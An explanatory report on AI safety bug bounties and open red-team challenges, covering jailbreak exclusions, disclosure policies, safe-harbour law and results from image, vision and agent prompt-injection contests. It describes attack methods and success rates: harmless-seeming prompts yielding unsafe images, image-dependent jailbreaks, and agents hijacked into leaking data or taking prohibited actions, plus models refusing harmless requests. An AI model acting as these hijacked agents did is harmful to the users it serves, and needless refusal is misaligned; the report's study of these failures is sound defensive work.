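Judges need to check that a biology answer is correct and complete, since a model can agree to help and then give useless instructions. OpenAI has good reason to keep its questions private, because publishing them would show attackers what it considers dangerous. But without the questions or the grading criteria, outsiders can't tell how demanding the test is.

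For a cloned voice, judges have to decide how closely it must match the speaker's real voice to count. They could ask people who know the speaker, or use speaker-comparison software with a threshold fixed in advance. The two methods may give different results, because a clone that fools a frightened parent over a bad phone line might still score below the software's threshold.

Judges also need to reproduce what the finder saw. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) explains why this is hard for Google. The same input can produce different outputs, so when staff fail to reproduce a report, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong or the failure happens about once in a hundred tries. A judge who tries 20 times has only an 18% chance of seeing a one-in-a-hundred failure.

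A bounty can require a minimum success rate so that judges don't spend time on flukes. In its public safety programme, OpenAI accepts attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's AI agent only if they work at least half the time. For image misuse, the same threshold would exclude serious failures, because a user can keep trying until an attempt works. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one forbidden image.

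OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement for the biology bounty covers every prompt, output, finding and message. This helps keep a working jailbreak from spreading, but prevents entrants from warning the public that a safeguard failed. Google asks only for reasonable notice before publication, so it has time to fix the problem. Brown and Jaycox sum up its policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". A voice company could combine the two approaches by keeping the jailbreak method secret but publishing how many entrants succeeded and when it fixed the flaw.

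A developer can block the exact prompt used in a jailbreak within hours, but a reworded version may still work. Training a filter on many variations takes longer and can cause more false alarms. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security holes, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which are often part of how a product works. Google usually responds to an abuse risk by keeping the feature and adding protections against large-scale misuse. Voice cloning is an abuse risk because fraudsters want the same feature that customers pay for. A consent check that accepts the wrong speaker is closer to an ordinary security hole, since the developer can repair it without removing the feature.

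### Why general programmes exclude jailbreaks

OpenAI's public safety programme, launched in March 2026, pays for reports in three main categories: harmful behaviour by AI agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and weaknesses in account controls. The jailbreaks it excludes include getting a model to use rude language or to repeat information anyone could find with a search engine.

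The account controls category covers ways of evading a ban, so it could still help protect people from deepfakes and voice fraud. Banning an abuser achieves little if they can quickly open another account.

Google has excluded jailbreaks for longer. When it extended its bounties to generative AI in 2023, it ruled out prohibited content that people produce in their own sessions, and it kept that exclusion when it launched a separate AI programme in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the company believes a reward programme is the wrong format for problems with content. It asks people to report those problems through the product, with details such as the model and the context. The bounty pays for attacks on other people, such as changing a victim's account or leaking private data.

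Brown and Jaycox gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person using it, which makes the harm to users hard to assess. Google rewards the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to decide whether two differently worded jailbreaks are the same flaw. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, in which case nobody could fix them all.

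### The case against excluding them

Google's argument about a user's own session fails when the output depicts or imitates somebody else, though it works better when a chatbot insults the user who asked it to. If a man uses an image generator to make a nude image from a colleague's photograph, the whole attack takes place in his session, but it harms the colleague. The same is true if he clones someone's voice and later uses it on the phone.

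Organisers can avoid most disputes over duplicates by defining the result they will pay for. Under OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rules, the full reward went to the first universal jailbreak that cleared all five questions, so nobody had to decide whether two partial successes were the same flaw. In December 2024, Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to recognise duplicates and classify their impact.

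Even if the supply of jailbreaks is endless, some are much harder to find than others. A fix that lengthens the search from ten minutes to a month would stop most casual abusers, though a determined criminal might carry on. Anthropic has accepted this reasoning for universal jailbreaks and runs a bounty for them.

Some exclusions are still sensible, because a company that paid for reports of every rude sentence would have less staff time for serious ones. But if it paid only for jailbreaks that could harm an identifiable person, it would exclude most trivial reports and still cover sexual deepfakes and cloned voices.

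### What 264 companies accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how 264 companies that sell AI products handle reports of flaws. They searched company websites, bounty platforms and the standard files in which websites publish security contacts. They found no channel for reporting flaws at 96 companies (36%).

Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers counted how often those policies listed each kind of finding as in or out of scope:

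| Kind of finding | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies were most willing to accept problems that resemble ordinary security holes. They rejected jailbreaks more often than they accepted them, and were divided on harmful output. Ten policies covered harmful output, but that category also includes insecure output, so a report of a deepfake would not necessarily earn a payment.

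The counts cover only policies with an explicit position. Companies that don't mention jailbreaks may still accept a report. Piao and colleagues cite Cursor, a coding tool whose policy didn't mention AI flaws but whose developer had fixed some.

The most common reason for an exclusion, given by eight companies, was that the problem had no demonstrable impact. Seven said the model was behaving as expected. Neither reason applies well to a sexual image of a real person, unless the company counts only damage to its own security.

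Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with about 320 publicly reported incidents involving these companies. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of the incidents and misinformation for another 15%, though bounties seldom cover either. The incident database relies heavily on news reports, so it probably overrepresents harms that attract journalists. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track reports of such harms and share the data with outside researchers, but they don't conclude that companies should pay for all of these reports.

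### Does anyone pay for voice or image misuse?

OpenAI's public programme doesn't list cloned voices or sexual deepfakes among the findings it pays for, and Google's leaves out content problems altogether. Someone who reports either to OpenAI has the best chance of payment under the clause that lets the company consider other flaws case by case.

Piao and colleagues found that some companies, including Adobe, which makes the Firefly image generator, handle AI flaws under their ordinary security policies, with no separate programme or reward amounts for AI. Under such a policy, a company might pay for an image generator flaw that exposes customers' private pictures, but not for a prompt that produces a fake nude.

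Some companies may be paying for reports of voice or image misuse without the public knowing. Piao and colleagues mention that companies introduced prices in 2024 for problems including the misuse of generated content, but they don't say whether that content was text, images or sound. Ten of the companies they studied also ran private bounties whose scope only invited researchers could see.

Such a bounty would not be hard to write. A voice-cloning service could hire ten actors who agree to the test in writing but never record the consent statement, and pay the full reward for a method that clones at least three of them from ordinary recordings. For images, adult volunteers could provide photographs of themselves, as the Reuters reporters who tested Grok did. Both tests would be realistic because nothing in the recordings or photographs would show that the people in them had agreed.

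### Safe harbour

People who test a safeguard usually have to do something the service's terms forbid, so the company could ban or sue them. A safe harbour clause is the company's promise not to ban or sue testers who follow its stated rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of those that didn't.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* argues that people who study AI safety have less protection than people who look for ordinary security holes. Those who look for security holes benefit from company promises, safeguards from the US Department of Justice and established customs for disclosing flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour for outside evaluation of AI.

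A company can waive only its own rights. Its promise doesn't prevent a stranger from suing a tester who cloned her voice without permission, and it doesn't bind prosecutors. In 2022 the Department of Justice adopted a policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal computer crime law (Mithani, 2025, *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). But a later administration could withdraw that policy, and it doesn't cover other crimes a test might involve.

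### Why a crowd cannot test for child abuse imagery

An entrant in a biology bounty proves success with a written answer, which the organiser can keep confidential. An entrant who proved that an image generator could make child sexual abuse material would commit a serious crime by making it, and could commit another by sending it to the company. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet confirms that creating, possessing or distributing such images is illegal in Britain even when AI made them.

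A volunteer tester also takes a risk when an attempt fails. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to consider permanently banning the account of anyone who tries to break rules on child abuse material, and a tester's request would look exactly like an abuser's.

These laws also restrict companies that want to test their own models. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that the law blocked developers from such testing or exposed them to significant legal risk, so they could not check whether their safeguards worked. Since 29 June 2026, Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has allowed ministers to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against prosecution. The regulations can attach conditions to each authorisation, impose fees and create fines for breaches.

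The Act doesn't protect testers until Parliament has approved the regulations and the government has then authorised the testers. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, authorised testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and helps remove abuse images. The defence can also cover offences involving sexual images of adults made or shared without consent, so it could eventually help people test for deepfakes.

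The same Act creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted for producing child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence was not yet in force when the Act became law. The government says it targets people who adapt models for this purpose, not the developers of general models that those people misuse.

US law offered testers less protection when Mithani described it in September 2025. No federal law protected companies or researchers who tested whether a model could make abuse images. Arkansas had exempted adversarial testing from its own law, but a tester there could still face federal charges. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states to create a safe harbour for good-faith prevention work and to clarify when an attempt is a crime. Testers protected by such state laws could still face federal charges, as in Arkansas.

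US federal law is narrower than British law in one respect. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal* explains that one of the main federal statutes covers images of nonexistent children only if the images are legally obscene. A tester can't rely on this limit, because they can't know in advance what a model will generate or how a court will judge it. Federal prosecutors have already used the statute against a man accused of generating such images with Stable Diffusion.

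The legal risk slows legitimate work. An engineer at Thorn, a charity that builds tools to detect child abuse material, told Mithani that his team had to wait for feedback from partners who were authorised to store and review such material. He said Thorn would do more red-teaming itself if the law were clearer.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, has proposed a narrow federal safe harbour for companies that test their models. The main danger is that abusers might pose as testers, so she suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. That would cover expert red-teaming but not a public bounty. British ministers could in theory authorise more people, but a company could hardly extend that authorisation to everyone who signed up on a website.

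A public bounty can still help by paying for flaws that entrants can demonstrate without making an illegal image. For example, the company could ban a test account the way it would ban an abuser's and pay anyone who finds a way to regain access.

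## What open red-team challenges have found

Much of the public evidence on what a crowd of outsiders can find comes from open red-team challenges. The largest have tested models that write text or carry out tasks, and few have tested models that make images.

### Adversarial Nibbler

Adversarial Nibbler was an open challenge to find innocent-looking prompts that produce unsafe images. An abuser could use such a prompt to get past a filter, and an ordinary user could type one by accident and see something violent.

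*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes the first round of the challenge, which ran from July to October 2023. Entrants typed a prompt and saw up to 12 pictures from DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, without knowing which model had made each one. When they found an unsafe picture, they submitted it with the prompt and labelled the harm. They competed for places on a leaderboard and a chance to publish, not for money.

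Of the 214 people who tried at least one prompt, 88 submitted a total of 1,518 prompt-image pairs. One participant tried more than 7,000 prompts and made about 37% of the submissions. Quaye and colleagues analyzed only a random sample of that person's submissions so that one participant's interests would not dominate the results.

Five professional raters judged each submission. An entrant earned a fifth of a point for every rater who considered the prompt safe and the image unsafe, and more for a varied set of prompts. The raters and the entrants often saw different harms:

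| Harm | Submissions that entrants labelled this way | Submissions that at least three raters labelled this way |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 821 | 769 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 3 |
| Violence | 322 | 214 |
| Hate symbols and harassment | 36 | 4 |

The entrants may have been right about the stereotypes. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds strongly affect what they recognise as a stereotype, and acknowledge that their 14 raters were probably less diverse than the entrants. A majority vote works well for nudity, but it can discard a harm that only members of the targeted group would notice.

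The researchers also ran automated safety filters on the submissions and compared the results with the raters' judgements. They counted an item as unsafe unless at least three raters called it safe.

| Raters' judgement | Filters' result | Share of prompts | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 43.9% | 25.7% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 14.8% | 60.6% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 32.8% | 9.9% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 8.6% | 3.7% |

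The filters missed about 69% of the prompts the raters considered unsafe, but only 14% of the unsafe images. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the entrants deliberately looked for prompts that seemed harmless.

The raters and the text filters both classified 657 of the prompts as safe, yet 64% of those prompts came with an image that the raters considered unsafe. A service could have stopped those images only by checking the finished pictures, so better text filters would not have solved the whole problem.

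### Later tests of image generators

Hardly anyone in Africa took part in the first round of the Adversarial Nibbler challenge, so the organisers held events in Ghana and Nigeria for the second, which ran from October 2023 to January 2024. Aroyo and Smith-Loud (2024), in *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge*, report that 83 of the second round's 111 participants came from sub-Saharan Africa and that the round added about 3,000 examples. Some participants objected to a picture of a cat's eye because cats are associated with witchcraft locally, a kind of harm that filters trained to detect blood and nudity aren't designed to catch.

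*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger project with students in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. It wasn't fully open, because universities recruited and rewarded the participants. At least 524 people submitted 26,139 prompt-image pairs, using models from the Stable Diffusion, Imagen and Muse families, among others. University staff checked the submissions.

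Stereotypes and bias made up the largest category, and sexual content was uncommon. Many failures were errors about local life. When a student in Ghana asked for an image of heart surgery by a surgeon from the Ewe, a West African people, the model drew a white man operating on a sheep. Only 83 of the project's roughly 20,500 distinct prompts had already appeared in Adversarial Nibbler, so the new participants found problems that the earlier ones had missed.

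The work can also distress the people who do it. In Punjab, where the organisers paid for a counsellor, roughly 39% of the students used the service.

The examples from 2023 are a poor guide to how current models behave. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) found that developers of current image generators have often blocked prompts that used to work, and that the automated judges common in this research are unreliable. The Nibbler data is still useful for comparing people's judgements with filter results.

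Participants in both projects used typed prompts, not uploaded photographs, so their results don't show how easily someone could turn a colleague's picture into a sexual deepfake.

### Two challenges for models that read images

Two challenges in spring 2025 don't help answer that question because they tested models that take in pictures and answer in text. These models can't make deepfakes, though they can reveal where someone lives or explain how to commit a crime.

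Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the Visual Vulnerabilities challenge from 19 March to 20 April. Entrants attacked six anonymized models. New tasks appeared in four weekly waves and ranged from getting a model to give weapons instructions to getting it to find a street address from a photograph of the skyline.

Under the rules of Gray Swan's *Visual Vulnerabilities* contest, an attack counted only if it depended on the image, so an entrant couldn't win by photographing a written request that would have worked just as well if typed. This kept the contest focused on the risk that image input adds. Gray Swan also banned automated tools and combined automated checks with expert review and manual appeals.

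Croft, in *Picture Perfect Jailbreaks*, reports 193,309 conversational turns, 41,233 submissions and 14,448 confirmed jailbreaks. Confirmed jailbreaks made up about 7.5% of turns, or 35% of submissions. Success rates per turn ranged from about 5.2% for the most resistant model to 9.4% for the least resistant.

The 14,448 attacks exploited a smaller number of flaws. The champion, Jay Rana, said he used one template for every task, with small adjustments. Many people could also earn credit for breaking the same model on the same task. A developer that fixed the weakness behind a popular method might stop thousands of these attacks at once.

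One of the judges had expected entrants to find the address sooner. He thought models were remarkably good at working out where a photograph was taken, but said the stronger ones recognised that they shouldn't give an address. Speaker identification raises a similar problem, because the developer has to restrain an ability the model already has.

Optical illusions caused the most trouble for the judges and took more of their time than any other category. When a model misjudged the lengths of two lines, the judges had to decide whether this was a safety failure or a harmless mistake.

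The other challenge, ATLAS 2025, drew 86 teams and had two phases, described in *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2025). In the first, teams received 180 harmful requests and had to pair each with an image and text that would get a model to answer it. They attacked two small models with public weights, so they could study the models' internals.

The top 20 teams then faced new requests and a third model whose internals they couldn't see. An AI judge decided whether each answer was harmful and on topic, and a team's score was its average success rate across the models.

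| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 96.95 | 93.56 |
| Lowest listed score | 50.00 | 17.11 |
| Score of the first-phase leader | 96.95 | 66.22 |
| Score of the eventual winner | 66.67 | 93.56 |

The first-phase leader fell to ninth place, which suggests that some methods suited particular requests or models. Part of the general decline was predictable, because the organisers had picked the top 20 for their high scores and some of those teams had probably been lucky. The harder tasks could explain much of the rest.

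ATLAS scored each team's finished entries, while the 7.5% rate for Visual Vulnerabilities includes every failed turn. The winning ATLAS score therefore doesn't mean that its models were 12 times easier to break than Gray Swan's.

The two challenges have some bearing on image generators, because a picture that can mislead a chatbot might also mislead the kind of filter that ChatGPT Images 2.5 uses to check uploaded photographs. Neither challenge tested such a filter, so their results are a reason to run that test but don't show how it would turn out.

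### Comparing 22 models

The agent challenge of March and April 2025 compared models much more broadly, this time as agents acting for a user. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also contributed.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper by Gray Swan and the institute, reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 simulated situations. They tried to make the agents leak private data, pursue forbidden goals, give prohibited information or take prohibited actions. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, including at least one against every model for each kind of behaviour tested.

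Gray Swan (2025) published success rates for each model, including these:

| Model | Successful attacks | Chats | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning mode) | 1,613 | 110,089 | 1.47% |
| GPT-4o | 2,415 | 100,109 | 2.41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2,446 | 94,850 | 2.58% |
| Grok 2 | 3,470 | 83,715 | 4.15% |
| o3-mini | 3,073 | 72,599 | 4.23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4,951 | 76,228 | 6.49% |

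Developers have since replaced these models, but the results are still useful. Attacks succeeded more than four times as often against the least resistant model as against the most resistant. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and scored higher on tests of ability, but it was no better at resisting attacks. Across all the models, the organisers found little consistent relationship between ability and resistance.

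The ranking didn't come from a controlled experiment. The number of chats varied widely between models, and OpenAI's o3 joined near the end, when entrants had already had weeks of practice. The organisers warn that this may have raised the success rate of attacks against it. Seven models remained anonymous at the labs' request, so a customer choosing between services can't see the whole ranking.

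Automated judges gave a quick first decision on each attack. Entrants could appeal, and staff at the UK institute reviewed every appeal. Independent review mattered because the sponsors included companies whose models were under attack. But appeals could correct only wrongly rejected attacks, because entrants had no reason to appeal when a judge wrongly accepted one. The organisers later applied a stricter automated judge before selecting 4,700 attacks for a reusable test.

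When successful attacks were tried on other models, those that worked against the more resistant models often worked against weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. A lab can therefore learn something from a challenge that didn't include its own model.

Gray Swan and its partners later repeated the exercise with 13 newer models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 8,648 successful attacks in 271,588 chats by 464 participants. Each participant saw the models under different random names, which made it harder for any model to gain a reputation. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), notes that participants again broke every model at least once. Vulnerability again differed sharply between models and had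 no consistent link to their ability.

Organisers have repeatedly held challenges on hijacking AI agents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's contest on this between late 2025 and August 2026, and describes a three-week public bounty for the same kind of attack.

### The missing voice challenge

No published open challenge appears to have asked entrants to make a cloning service copy the voice of someone who hasn't consented, or tested whether a conversational model will imitate a voice it should refuse to. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) surveys the many other speech contests researchers have organised, which cover the quality of synthetic speech, the detection of fakes and the disguising of speakers' voices.

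The closest thing to a red-team challenge is the 2024 VoicePrivacy Attacker contest. Entrants tried to identify the speakers in recordings that software had altered to hide their identities. This software is a real safeguard, but it doesn't protect speakers from having their voices imitated.

In 2021, 54 teams took part in a detection contest whose recordings had passed through a telephone system or audio compression. All the deepfake detectors had trouble with fakes made by unfamiliar methods, and almost all relied on clues in the parts of the recordings where nobody was speaking.

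A contest the following year added background noise and music. When the best detectors were set to miss fakes and wrongly flag genuine recordings at the same rate, that rate (the equal error rate) was above 20%. By 2024, entrants in a related contest who could use outside data and models had much lower error rates.

Other contests have also focused on defences or quality. The *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (2025) ran entrants' detectors on unseen recordings. The FTC offered a top prize of $25,000 for ways to protect people from voice cloning. One winner, OriginStory, uses sensors to measure signals from the throat and mouth, so that a recording can carry proof that a human spoke. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 voice models by asking users which answers they preferred.

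A good detector might help a bank that receives a suspicious call, but it can't measure how many impostors would get past a cloning company's consent check. Only attacks on the cloning service itself could measure that, and no such results are public for any company.

For images, too, no published open challenge appears to have tested whether entrants could make an editing model produce sexual pictures from photographs of consenting adult volunteers.

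### How instructions change the results

Organisers of an open red-team challenge have to tell entrants what to look for, and the wording may affect what they find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, using AI attackers instead of people.

They first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and identified 13 ways in which the instructions and set-up differed. Some instructions simply asked for bad behaviour, while others gave several hundred words of rules and examples. They then took five real sets of instructions, including ones from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, and rewrote each for three kinds of harm: physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy.

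For each kind, one version of the instructions named only the general harm, another named a narrower type, and the most precise also gave an example of that type. There were 45 sets of instructions in all. An AI model wrote 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five text models with public weights, making 22,500 attempts. The researchers removed faulty responses, and another AI model judged the remaining 20,812.

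| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Precision about the harm | General 18.3%; narrower 16.1%; most precise 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%; medium 14.9%; long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%; without 14.4% |
| Definition of the harm | With 15.1%; without 18.7% |

The success rate for physical harm fell from 14.6% with the general instructions to 12.5% with the most precise. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% as the instructions became more precise, then rose to 22.7% with the most precise. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a danger the model is well guarded against makes it more likely to refuse, but that a precise target can otherwise help the attacker focus.

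A typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change in the model under attack altered them by about 1.31. If an attack started with a 17% chance of success, the first change would raise it to about 20% and the second to about 21%.

The four features in the table together explained only about 6% of the variation in results. The comparison also depends on which models the researchers included, since the choice of model could matter much more in a group with more varied defences.

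The evidence is strongest for precision, because the researchers varied it deliberately. Whether the instructions contained examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals they came from, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that some other feature of those originals could therefore explain the difference. They found the same main patterns when they used a leading commercial model as the attacker and, separately, as the target.

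People might respond differently, since a prize-seeking entrant can ignore a poor example, ask the organisers a question or learn from other competitors. The two image projects weakly suggest that guidance affects people too. Participants used similar submission forms, but the students in Africa and India also attended workshops that encouraged them to draw on local culture. These students submitted mostly cultural problems, while more than half of the first Nibbler submissions were sexual. The participants and models also differed, so the workshops may explain only part of the contrast.

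Feffer and colleagues advise organisers to publish their instructions, or at least describe them if the exact text would be dangerous. They also warn against treating a lack of findings as proof that a model is safe, since the instructions may have directed entrants to look elsewhere. Organisers could cheaply measure how instructions affect entrants by randomly assigning different versions.

The instructions for a voice-cloning challenge would need to include examples other than politicians. Otherwise, entrants might spend the whole contest attacking the protections for famous voices, and the organisers would learn little about whether a fraudster could clone an ordinary person's voice from a voicemail greeting.

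## How bounties and challenges are priced

No public bounty program lists a price for getting a voice-cloning service to copy a stranger's voice. The closest comparisons are the bounties companies pay to people who find other failures in AI systems.

In July 2026 OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology from $25,000 to $50,000, for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Its public safety programme pays up to $7,500 for a report if the problem is severe and consistently reproducible and the finder recommends clear steps to fix it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* gives the top base reward in Google's AI programme as $20,000, which multipliers can raise to $30,000.

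OpenAI pays its largest bounties for conventional security vulnerabilities. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an exceptional finding can earn a base reward of $100,000, plus bonuses that OpenAI introduced in November.

| Programme | What earns the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | A universal jailbreak | $50,000 |
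| OpenAI's safety programme | A severe, reproducible safety problem | Up to $7,500 |
| OpenAI's security programme | An exceptional critical security hole | Up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| Google's AI programme | A serious flaw in a flagship AI product | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers |
| Gray Swan's Visual Vulnerabilities challenge, 2025 | Success at the set tasks | Shares of $60,000 |
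| Gray Swan's agent challenge, 2025 | Success at the set tasks | Shares of $171,800 |

A bounty's maximum reward is a poor guide to what most people earn. OpenAI's security bounty paid up to $20,000 when it began in April 2023, but Fortune (2023) found that the average payout was $1,287.50 and that most rewards were between $200 and $300.

The average reward per report also varies with who takes part. In the first year of Google's AI bounties, Brown and Jaycox counted more than 140 reports and $50,000 in rewards, or about $360 a report. Only about one report in six led Google to change a product, so each change cost roughly $2,100 in rewards. At an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025, Google paid over $400,000 for just over 70 reports, or about $5,700 each, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The invited specialists probably filed fewer weak reports, so the higher average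 doesn't show that Google was paying more for the same flaw.

Most companies don't set separate prices for AI flaws. Piao and colleagues studied 264 companies and found 33 bounties with public rewards for AI flaws. Twenty priced these flaws like any others of the same severity, nine paid more and four paid less. None of the nine paid more for an AI flaw than for the worst traditional security flaw. The companies that paid less may have thought AI flaws were less damaging or easier to find. Few of the companies accept jailbreaks, so these prices are weak evidence of what a researcher would earn for getting a model to produce a sexual deepfake or a cloned voice.

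### The entrant's calculation

Someone deciding whether to enter a bounty has to weigh an uncertain prize against time that could earn money elsewhere:

expected gain = chance of winning × prize − hours × value of an hour

Suppose a hobbyist and a specialist each plan to spend 40 hours on OpenAI's biology bounty. Their chances of winning and the value of their time are invented.

| | Hobbyist | Specialist |
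|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 2% | 20% |
| Value of an hour | $25 | $150 |
| Cost of 40 hours | $1,000 | $6,000 |
| Expected gain with a $25,000 prize | −$500 | −$1,000 |
| Expected gain with a $50,000 prize | $0 | $4,000 |

If the prize is $25,000, neither the hobbyist nor the specialist should enter for the money alone. Doubling it lets the hobbyist break even, while the specialist gains $4,000 on average. She still has a four-in-five chance of winning nothing, so she may prefer a contract that guarantees $6,000.

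When only the first success earns the full reward, as under OpenAI's original GPT-5.5 rules, a larger prize can attract more competitors and so reduce each entrant's chance of winning. If 20 equally skilled people compete for $25,000, with a 60% chance that one of them wins, each has a 3% chance and expected winnings of $750. If doubling the prize to $50,000 attracts 20 more equally skilled people and raises the overall chance to 75%, each entrant's chance falls to just under 1.9%. OpenAI is then more likely to learn of a flaw, but each entrant's expected winnings rise by only a quarter, to about $940.

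The formula assumes that entrants spend all 40 hours. Someone who realises after five hours that the task is too hard can stop, so the average attempt takes less time than the formula assumes. The formula also leaves out rewards other than money. Gray Swan gave the top ten entrants in its agent challenge fast-tracked job interviews, and its public leaderboard let them build a reputation. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement makes a biology jailbreak much less useful to someone looking for work, so OpenAI probably has to pay more to attract the same person.

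### What each kind of prize rewards

| Prize | Effort it rewards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First success | Finding one hard result quickly | People who doubt they can be first may not try |
| Payment per finding | Finding many separate results | Entrants may choose easy targets or split one flaw into several reports |
| Leaderboard | Working through many tasks | Entrants may repeat a method that scores well instead of looking for new ones |
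| Partial award | Making progress towards a hard result | Judges have to decide what incomplete work is worth |

Gray Swan's agent challenge combined several of these. It paid for overall rank, for large numbers of successful attacks, for being first to make a particular model misbehave in a particular way, and for a newcomer's first success. The top five all finished with 924 distinct successes, probably because they had run out of targets, and were ranked by speed. First place paid only $2,000, and the fourth-placed entrant earned the most overall, $9,262. Of the almost 2,000 participants, 161 won money, and the top ten took about 31% of the pool.

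The challenge also paid people who found models refusing harmless requests. A voice-cloning challenge could likewise pay people who find cases where the consent check wrongly rejects genuine speakers. Otherwise, a service could do well in the challenge by rejecting nearly everyone.

If the specialist expected a 25% chance of a $4,000 partial award in OpenAI's biology bounty, that would add $1,000 to her expected gain and cancel her loss at the old prize. But she can't count on a partial award, because OpenAI grants them at its discretion.

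Prizes also affect when people report what they find. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (2016) models a reward that grows steadily to compensate for the increasing difficulty of finding each new bug:

R(t) = R₀ + ε × t

Here R₀ is the starting reward, ε is the daily increase and t is the number of days. The company pays only the first person to report a bug, so a finder who waits may earn more, or nothing if someone else reports it first. Suppose the reward starts at $5,000 and grows by $100 a day, and there is a 1% chance each day that someone else reports the bug. Waiting one more day adds $100 to the reward but carries an expected loss of $50 (1% of $5,000), so the finder should wait. The gain and the expected loss are equal once the reward reaches $10,000, which takes 50 days, and the bug stays unfixed during that time. If the daily chance of someone else reporting it were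 3%, the finder should report it immediately.

A company that raises its rewards creates a similar temptation to delay reporting. Anyone who found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in June could have earned an extra $25,000 by reporting it in July. When OpenAI raised its security rewards in November, it applied the new rates to reports still awaiting an award. As Pogorelec explains, it also promised to pay the difference on bounties from the previous 30 days. Researchers who expect such adjustments have less reason to wait.

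### Comparing $4 with $50,000

The $60,000 pool for Visual Vulnerabilities works out to about $4 for each of its 14,448 confirmed jailbreaks. OpenAI's reward for one universal jailbreak is about 12,000 times that amount, but a universal jailbreak isn't necessarily 12,000 times harder to find.

Gray Swan fixed the prize pool in advance, so if entrants had found twice as many jailbreaks, the average paid per jailbreak would have halved to about $2, even if the models were no weaker. Many of the jailbreaks also relied on the same method. If the 14,448 jailbreaks came from 100 methods, for example, Gray Swan paid an average of about $600 per method.

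The tasks were also very different. A success in Visual Vulnerabilities meant that one model failed at one task, while OpenAI requires one prompt that works on every question. The $4 is an average of money paid for successes, while the $50,000 is an offer that OpenAI pays only if someone succeeds.

The $4 per jailbreak also leaves out much of the labour. If each of the 193,309 conversational turns took two minutes, entrants worked about 6,400 hours for $60,000, or a little over $9 an hour. Hiring them at $50 an hour would have cost about $320,000, or $22 per jailbreak, so people who took part for fun or reputation effectively subsidised the test.

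### Does an unclaimed reward measure security?

If nobody claims OpenAI's $50,000 reward, that may suggest, but does not prove, that the safeguards cost at least that much to break. The computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed a related measure in the early 2000s. In his vulnerability market, a company offers a reward for a new flaw and raises it until somebody sells one. The final price is an estimate of what it costs to find a flaw, and customers can use it to compare products.

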